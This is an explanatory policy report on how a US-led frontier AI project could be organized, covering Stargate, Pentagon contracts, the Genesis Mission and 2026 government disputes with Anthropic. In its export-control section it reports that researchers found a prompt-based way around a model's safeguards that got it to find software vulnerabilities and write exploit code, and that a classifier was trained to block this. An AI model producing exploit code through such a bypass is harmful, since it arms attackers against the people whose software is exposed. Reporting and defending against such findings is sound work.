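# How a US-led AI project could be organized: private companies, a state project or an allied consortium

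## The three versions and the decisions each must settle

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and a commission that advises the US Congress have proposed ways for the United States and its allies to organize the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. Most of these plans aim for democracies to have the most advanced systems before authoritarian states do, but they differ over who should build them. Some would leave the work to private companies, with government supporting or supervising them. Others would put the US government in charge, or create an organization that several allied governments own together.

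### Frontier models and the cost of training

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier developers, the organizations that train these models, are currently companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During training, many thousands of specialized chips process text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its output. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it, so theft is a recurring worry in the proposals.

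Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. The data center for such a run would need tens of millions of the leading chips of the time and 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

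Training costs have risen along with the amount of computation. In 2024, Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Building the cluster of chips typically cost about ten times as much. Belfield expected runs to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Forethought, a research organization, later forecast in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that the largest run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Very few organizations could pay either amount, though the two forecasts may not cover the same costs, since Belfield separates the run from the cluster and Forethought does not.

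The hardware is also concentrated in a few places. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimated that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. But US chip supply depends on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and companies in South Korea and Japan. At many steps of the supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, which gives allies bargaining power. All of this assumes, as Belfield states openly, that more computing power will keep producing better models. Large gains in algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for a joint megaproject.

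### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a footnote, he credited the name to a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and said the paper would lay out roughly the same plan.

Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use its lead to build military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and to offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, which he calls the carrot. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US program that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, the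 remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

The strategy rests on a pessimistic view of what AI does if left alone. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI favors democracy, and noted that it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If a lead of that length mattered much less, or if the coalition could not turn it into a lasting advantage, the strategy would lose most of its point. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests.

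The entente strategy does not specify who builds the models, so it is compatible with all three ways of organizing the work. The 2024 essay calls only for close cooperation between companies and democratic governments. In the 2026 essay, coalition members share chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another, while each keeps full authority over its own affairs. Such an alliance of states need not own a model or a data center.

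### Three versions and the ground between them

In the lab-led version, private companies build the most advanced AI, and government helps as customer, funder or regulator. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, made proposals of this kind in 2026. Ryan (2026) summarizes their main mechanism in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Third parties would test models above a certain computing threshold, and the state could block or reverse a release if independent assessors found unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei also wants limits on government, and doubts that it will be safe to entrust AI fully to either companies or government.

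In the state-run version, often called nationalization or an AI Manhattan Project, the US government owns or commands the project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known example in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness. In his description, a government project is under way by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers working in a secure location.

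In an allied consortium, several governments share the cost, ownership and control of advanced AI development. Forethought proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the international body that set up a shared satellite network in the 1960s. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the consortium would hire one or more companies to train the AI.

The three versions are points on a range. At one end, the government signs contracts with companies that stay private. It goes a step further when it directs them by law. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government can also buy a minority stake, which may give it information and some votes but not control. Full ownership goes further,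 but the owner need not run the project itself. Most US nuclear weapons laboratories are contractor-operated, meaning that the government owns them and a company or university runs them under contract. Shared ownership divides the owner's rights among several governments.

A proposal's name is a poor guide to where it falls on this range. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program", but the specific actions it lists under that heading are multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and a priority rating for their suppliers. Aschenbrenner's project is harder to place. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history. Yet Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* allows for arrangements short of literal nationalization,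 such as a relationship like the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture that the labs join more or less voluntarily. Both readings are possible because a company can remain legally private while officials make the decisions that matter.

Belfield proposes another hybrid, a US-led public-private partnership with allies, and takes the F-35 fighter program as the closest precedent. The United States leads the program and Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft. Allied governments take part in three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get their planes. Belfield notes that the program is notorious for running late and over budget.

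### When the proposals appeared

Belfield lists discussions of joint international AI projects going back to 2019, but the current debate took shape in 2023. That July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described two relevant bodies: a public-private partnership to develop frontier AI and spread access to it, and a safety research project modeled on the ITER fusion reactor and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Aschenbrenner's essay followed in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how to set up and secure a national project, dates the idea's arrival in the mainstream to that essay. Belfield's paper came in September 2024 and Amodei's first essay in October. On November 19 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its recommendation, in a report that all 12 members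 had voted to approve. Forethought began publishing on the subject in December 2024 with *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues suggested a joint project of mid-sized economies without the United States, and in January 2026 Forethought opened a seven-part series with its proposal for a consortium.

Writers on this subject have different goals in mind. Many write of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which loosely means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Forethought adds that the AI must do it more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", while Aschenbrenner is mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI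 much smarter than humans. The choice of goal affects the project's design, because a project that stops at the level of a skilled worker needs less money and fewer safeguards than one that continues to superintelligence.

### The decisions that any design must answer

Belfield ranked a private, a national and a US-led allied project on seven properties. The allied project came first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgment, and Belfield writes that the field has no consensus. They also treat each version as a fixed package. Forethought, writing about whether there should be one Western project or several, concluded that the difference between a good and a bad version of either matters more than the choice between them. That is a reason to consider the design decisions one at a time.

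Whoever owns the model controls its weights and has the right to copy, sell or publish them. The owner and the builder can be different organizations. In Forethought's plan, a contracted company trains the model and the consortium owns it.

Each version must also settle who pays. Belfield observed in 2024 that companies and investors expected a return from frontier AI and were already willing to invest tens of billions of dollars, so Washington would probably rather use that money in a larger project than replace it. Situational Awareness instead describes Congress appropriating trillions for chips and power. Forethought proposes selling part of the consortium's equity in stages to finance successive training runs.

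The US government could play a heavy role with either one developer or several. As Forethought points out, defense contracts and public-private partnerships would let the government work closely with several at once. A merger of the leading labs, which Aschenbrenner expects, would leave only one developer.

Each design must settle who may see the weights, who may see the research methods and who may use the finished model, and it can set different rules for each. A developer might guard its weights closely and still sell access to its model to millions of people. RAND has defined five security levels for protecting weights, from SL1, which stops amateur attackers, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3.

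If a regulator can stop a release but not the training run, the weights will still exist, and the developer can use them internally or a spy can steal them. In Amodei's proposal, as Ryan describes it, the state's power applies to release. Forethought's proposal would also cover training. Members would need the consortium's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP, and the consortium's data centers would have kill switches.

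Finally, a design must establish who answers for harm, whether by taking responsibility for a bad decision or by compensating the people it hurt. Aschenbrenner addresses responsibility by placing superintelligence under a government chain of command, subject to the constitution and the courts. Forethought's draft treaty provides for votes on enforcement and on which countries are in good standing, but it has no clause on compensation.

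On these six questions, the three example proposals compare as follows. Aschenbrenner deliberately left the legal form of the state-run project open.

| Question | Lab-led version (Amodei, 2026) | State-run version (Situational Awareness, 2024) | Allied consortium (Forethought, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the model? | The company that trains it | Left open; possibly a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government | The consortium, in which members hold equity |
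| Who pays? | The companies and their investors | Largely Congress | Members and other investors, who buy equity |
| How many developers? | Several companies | One, after the leading labs merge | One or more companies under contract |
| Who may see what? | Outside testers examine powerful models; coalition members share chips | Vetted researchers work in secure facilities | Founding members each hold part of the encrypted weights; countries in good standing can buy restricted use |
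| Who can stop a run or release? | Government can block or reverse a release | The government chain of command | Release needs two-thirds of votes; founding members have access to kill switches |
| Who answers for harm? | The company, under regulation and its own oversight body | The government, through its chain of command | The members vote on enforcement; no clause on compensation |

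## Backing private companies: data centers, defense contracts and research partnerships

A government that lets private companies develop frontier models can still support their data centers, buy their services or work with them on research. The United States has done all three since January 2025. Federal and state officials have supported the Stargate data centers, the Pentagon has bought services from four developers, and the Department of Energy has brought dozens of companies into a science program called the Genesis Mission. These arrangements give officials some rights over the work they pay for or license, but little say over how the companies train their most advanced models.

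### Who owns and finances Stargate

OpenAI and three partners announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* describes a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the US software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI would have exclusive use of the data centers.

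The US government was not one of those shareholders. SoftBank planned to borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), so the partners needed less of their own cash than the announced sum.

Several companies own and build the Stargate sites. Data Center Dynamics thought that the first, in Abilene, Texas, was probably an existing Oracle project on premises leased from the developer Crusoe. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips there and OpenAI as their user. Vantage Data Centers is building the Stargate Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, and VoltaGrid will supply its power.

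### How much of Stargate exists

Because the spending is spread over so many companies, it is hard to say how much of the $500 billion they have committed or spent. At an even pace over the four-year period, the partners would have invested about $235 billion by early December 2026.

Construction records provide a rough check on spending. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks the Abilene campus first among data center projects under construction in Texas in 2026. The $89.5 billion covers every company building in the state. It excludes other states and may also exclude finished buildings and the chips inside them, so it doesn't show how much the partners have spent. Still, it suggests that construction in Texas, where Stargate began, was worth far less than the announced sum.

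The New Mexico site was still under construction in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of a review by the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, described serious risks to the project 18 months after its launch. According to the summary, the organizers still had to prove that they could build working infrastructure on the promised scale.

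OpenAI made a further commitment in August 2026, when it leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is twice the power that Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need. SoftBank was already OpenAI's shareholder and fundraiser, and the lease makes a SoftBank company its landlord too.

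### What government gave Stargate

At the launch, the federal contribution was political support. The partners announced the project at the White House and presented it as a way to protect the national security of America and its allies. The founding announcement lists private and foreign investors but no federal grant or loan.

State permits have mattered more to construction. On November 19, 2026, Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines at Stargate Frontier, totaling 2,582 megawatts. The state had just ended a two-month pause in approving gas plants for data centers. Thomas (2026) notes in *Texas Clears the Way* that an earlier permit for 709 megawatts covered less than half of what the campus needs.

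Construction at Frontier was well under way by then. A refusal could have left the owners with expensive buildings and too little electricity, so the state had bargaining power. The state may use that power again. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until new guardrails were in place.

A permit lets officials set conditions on the engines, inspect the plant and delay its expansion, but it does not entitle them to see what OpenAI trains at the site, order a safety test or stop a particular training run. Once the plant is running, the state also loses much of the influence it had while the company was waiting for approval.

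### The Pentagon as a customer

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. In such a workflow, an AI system carries out a series of steps with limited human direction. The office also expected military staff to gain experience with frontier models, and the companies to learn more about national security needs.

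*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts last two years, so the original terms should run until about July 2027. The Pentagon can pay up to a contract's ceiling, but actual spending may be much lower.

Even at their ceiling, the defense contracts are small for the companies. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million of OpenAI's contract evenly over two years, OpenAI would receive $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.25% of its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $10 billion according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI could lose the contract without having to change its plans for training or release.

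The government probably has somewhat more influence than revenue alone suggests. A defense contract may help a company win other government customers, and a public quarrel with the Pentagon could drive some away. But these effects depend on reputation, and officials cannot use them to demand a specific change to a model.

Under a contract, the Pentagon can choose the tasks, test what it receives and stop placing orders. But an ordinary purchase does not give it the right to inspect a supplier's unreleased models, direct the supplier's next training run or block a release to other customers. It would have to negotiate such rights separately or find them in law. The Pentagon turned to legal powers in its later dispute with Anthropic.

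### What the Genesis Mission must build

President Trump created the Genesis Mission through an executive order on November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission's main product is a shared research platform for scientists, and the order does not direct the Department of Energy to build a general-purpose model to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

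The department must connect its supercomputers and secure cloud services with federal scientific data, AI agents and laboratory equipment, some of it robotic. The platform must also offer foundation models (models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields.

The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Within 270 days, by August 21, 2026, the department had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of them. These duties depend on funding from Congress.

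Private companies own some of the hardware. For example, the government leases the Lux system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory operates the machine and supplies the data, space, power and cooling, one of its officials told GovCIO Media. As the operator, it can decide who uses Lux and for what, while the state of Texas has no comparable role at Stargate Frontier.

### Which companies joined

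In December 2025 the department signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, all of which had either answered a request for information or had active projects with the department. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras, and the cloud company CoreWeave among them. OpenAI, which already worked across the national laboratories, also signed. Radical AI, a New York company with no active project with the department, negotiated with officials to adapt its memorandum to its expertise, according to FedScoop.

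Partners now take part mainly through a consortium. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that by July 2026 the consortium included all 17 of the department's national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, which had together committed more than $800 million in support. This included computing credits, access to models, staff expertise and some direct funding. By November the consortium had grown to around 70 organizations, and industry had committed $2.5 billion to the whole mission, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

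That is more than three times the combined ceiling of the four defense contracts. In this program, companies both sell to the government and give it computing power and model access. They may hope to gain scientific data, future customers or goodwill. A company that donates services can withdraw them more easily than a contractor can.

### Who owns the data and the models

The binding terms are in contracts for individual projects. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains templates that the parties can still adjust. An "other transaction" is a flexible federal agreement that falls outside the usual rules for purchases and grants.

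Under the sample terms for work with a national laboratory, each party owns what it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. The rules become more complicated when a laboratory and a company take an existing model and train it further on project data. The template offers three choices:

- The party that does the further training owns the new weights, subject to the license of the original model.
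- The laboratory and the company own the new weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the model's design and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task.

Under all three, a company keeps the model it brought to the project. The other participants get a revocable license to use it for the project and need a separate license to use it after the project ends. The government gets a permanent, royalty-free license to what the project itself produces. Companies can have some of that material kept confidential, and the sample data agreement sets that period at five years.

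The terms also protect the laboratories' data. The parties must approve any cloud service in advance, and the service must have controls that stop its provider from keeping the data or training on it. Without these controls, a developer could take part mainly to collect scientific data for its next commercial model.

For two years after an agreement ends, a recipient needs the department's approval to share unpublished results with foreign-owned organizations. This includes companies from allied countries as well as rivals, although the parties may release material freely to the public. Allied governments can seek access by other routes. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that the department and Japan agreed on a $1 billion information-sharing partnership in June 2026.

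### What the department can order, see and stop

The department has much stronger rights over a Genesis project than Texas has over Stargate. In the milestone version of the contract, the department pays only after accepting a completed piece of work. It holds a go or no-go review after six months and can terminate the agreement if the recipient misses a deadline. Auditors have unrestricted access to records relevant to the funded research. A laboratory can stop a recipient's activities there if the recipient breaks the laboratory's safety or security rules.

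These rights cover only the project. The department's technical representative cannot demand work outside the agreed scope, and the auditors have no access to a company's unrelated training runs. If OpenAI or Anthropic supplies a model to a fusion project, the department can control how the project uses the model but cannot use the contract to stop the company from training a more capable one elsewhere.

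Before the partners release a project model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, they must test it for misuse and assess its safety. They do this work themselves, and only for the project's models, so it does not replace a general review of frontier releases.

### The budget and the results so far

The sums attached to the Genesis Mission include commitments, awards and budget requests, which are easy to confuse. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reported the first awards. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) covers a larger round in July. Wilkinson describes where the mission stood a year after its launch.

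| Amount | What it is | Position in late November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Committed | Wilkinson |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other support from industry | Committed | Wilkinson |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | Rejected by both chambers of Congress | Wilkinson |
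| $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in a Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law | Wilkinson |
| $320 million | AI-for-science projects, largely at national laboratories | Announced in December 2025 | Zhang |
| $293 million | Funding call for research teams | First 278 projects selected in July 2026 | U.S. Department of Energy |

These amounts should not be added together because some may overlap. The agencies' $5 billion may also include money they would have spent on related research anyway. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

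Gil says a lack of money is limiting the mission. The department is operating at last year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. Gil also wants Congress to write the mission into law, which would make it harder for a later president to end. Even the rejected $1.2 billion request was little more than one percent of the $100 billion that Stargate's partners said they would deploy immediately.

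The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals, the most for any of its funding calls. Of the 278 projects chosen in July, universities lead 168, national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead only 19, though 157 companies take part in some role. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. Further awards in October brought the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

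So far, most of the results are organizational. The department has unveiled the platform, recruited partners and chosen research teams. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and one year is too short to judge its progress. The six-month reviews, which should begin in early 2027 for the first teams, will give an earlier indication of whether the projects work.

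### Signs that backing is going wrong

An agency is vulnerable if it cannot replace a supplier. The Pentagon reduced this risk by choosing four companies, but that protects it only if a second model can do the same job. A national laboratory could spend years building its research process around one company's model, then have to accept that company's price for a new license when the project ends. The Energy Department wants Genesis products to be "architecture-agnostic", or independent of any one type of computing system. Regular trials with a rival model would show whether a laboratory could switch.

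Public loan guarantees would be a more expensive mistake. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies in that position must borrow or draw on savings, and some may ask the government to guarantee their loans. They may not need this help urgently, since an Epoch AI study of Anthropic in August judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

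If a government guarantees a loan and the borrower fails, taxpayers cover the loss. In return for the guarantee, officials could demand inspection rights, reserved computing time or a say over releases. If they ask for nothing, the public takes on that risk while the owners keep control. The guarantee would also give the government a financial reason to keep the borrower in business, which could make officials more reluctant to halt a profitable but dangerous model.

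Companies can announce data centers long before they build them. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a site that still has no power supply or working chips two years after its announcement is behind the leading projects. For Stargate, the useful measures of progress are the megawatts and chips in operation. For the Genesis Mission, the useful measure is the computing hours that partners have delivered and researchers have used, because companies can assign a high dollar value to credits that nobody uses.

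## Directing private companies by law without owning them

Officials who want more from a company than it agrees to sell need a law that lets them give orders, or a threat serious enough to make the company comply. In 2026 the US government used both on Anthropic without buying a share in it. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then excluded Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain. The White House set up a voluntary system for testing new models, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

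### What the Pentagon demanded

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

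In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

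*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) presents the government's argument that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers. The legal dispute was about what else the Pentagon could do to a company that refused its terms.

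### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other work. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

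Hegseth's threat went further than a demand for information. As jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, earlier administrations mostly used the Act to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An order to reserve computing time for the Pentagon would resemble those uses, but it is less clear that the Act can force a company to sell a product on terms it offers to nobody. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise.

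Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide how far the Act reaches. But the threat later hurt the government's case. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's suit in California, pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, only days before Hegseth declared it a danger.

### Two supply-chain statutes and two rulings

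On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation rested on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence or command forces, but only if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert the system. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The statute bars court review in some circumstances, but an early analysis in Lawfare identified several ways around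 the bar, and Lin later decided the case.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is worded more broadly, covering the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. A company must bring its challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 does not authorize the government to ban a supplier across other agencies or to order contractors to drop unrelated business with it. The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page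 memorandum. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The appeals court reached a different result under the 2018 Act, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority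 reasoned that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive, so the court had to consider what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares that worry.

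Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but under Lin's ruling it may not order its contractors to shun Anthropic altogether. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

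A designation can exclude a supplier, but it cannot force one to build or deliver anything. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities" and did not get the contract terms he wanted from Anthropic. The power is more useful as a threat, because other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

### Testing by executive order

An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

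President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, on advanced AI innovation and security stayed well within the limit. It set up voluntary cooperation between developers and government on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Because developers could legally decline to take part, the order gave officials no means of stopping a release that worried them, and they soon looked for one in export law.

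### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

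The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a single company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The department threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The public account of its reasons comes largely from Anthropic.

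The order, issued under export law, covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even a nationality check at login would not have been enough, because many businesses connect Claude to their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that these businesses might also have to screen the employees and automated systems that send Claude requests.

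Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code. The company clearly stood to benefit from that result. Still, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, as reported in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

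Congress did not know the basis for the decision either. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what would end the restrictions and who would decide.

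### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the department issued its order. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

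On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing. The June 2 order was meant to encourage this kind of cooperation. Some of the promises continued nearly two years of work with the government, so the export controls do not explain all of them. But Anthropic announced the expanded version on the day the controls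 ended, after more than two weeks without its best product, so it is hard to call that cooperation entirely voluntary.

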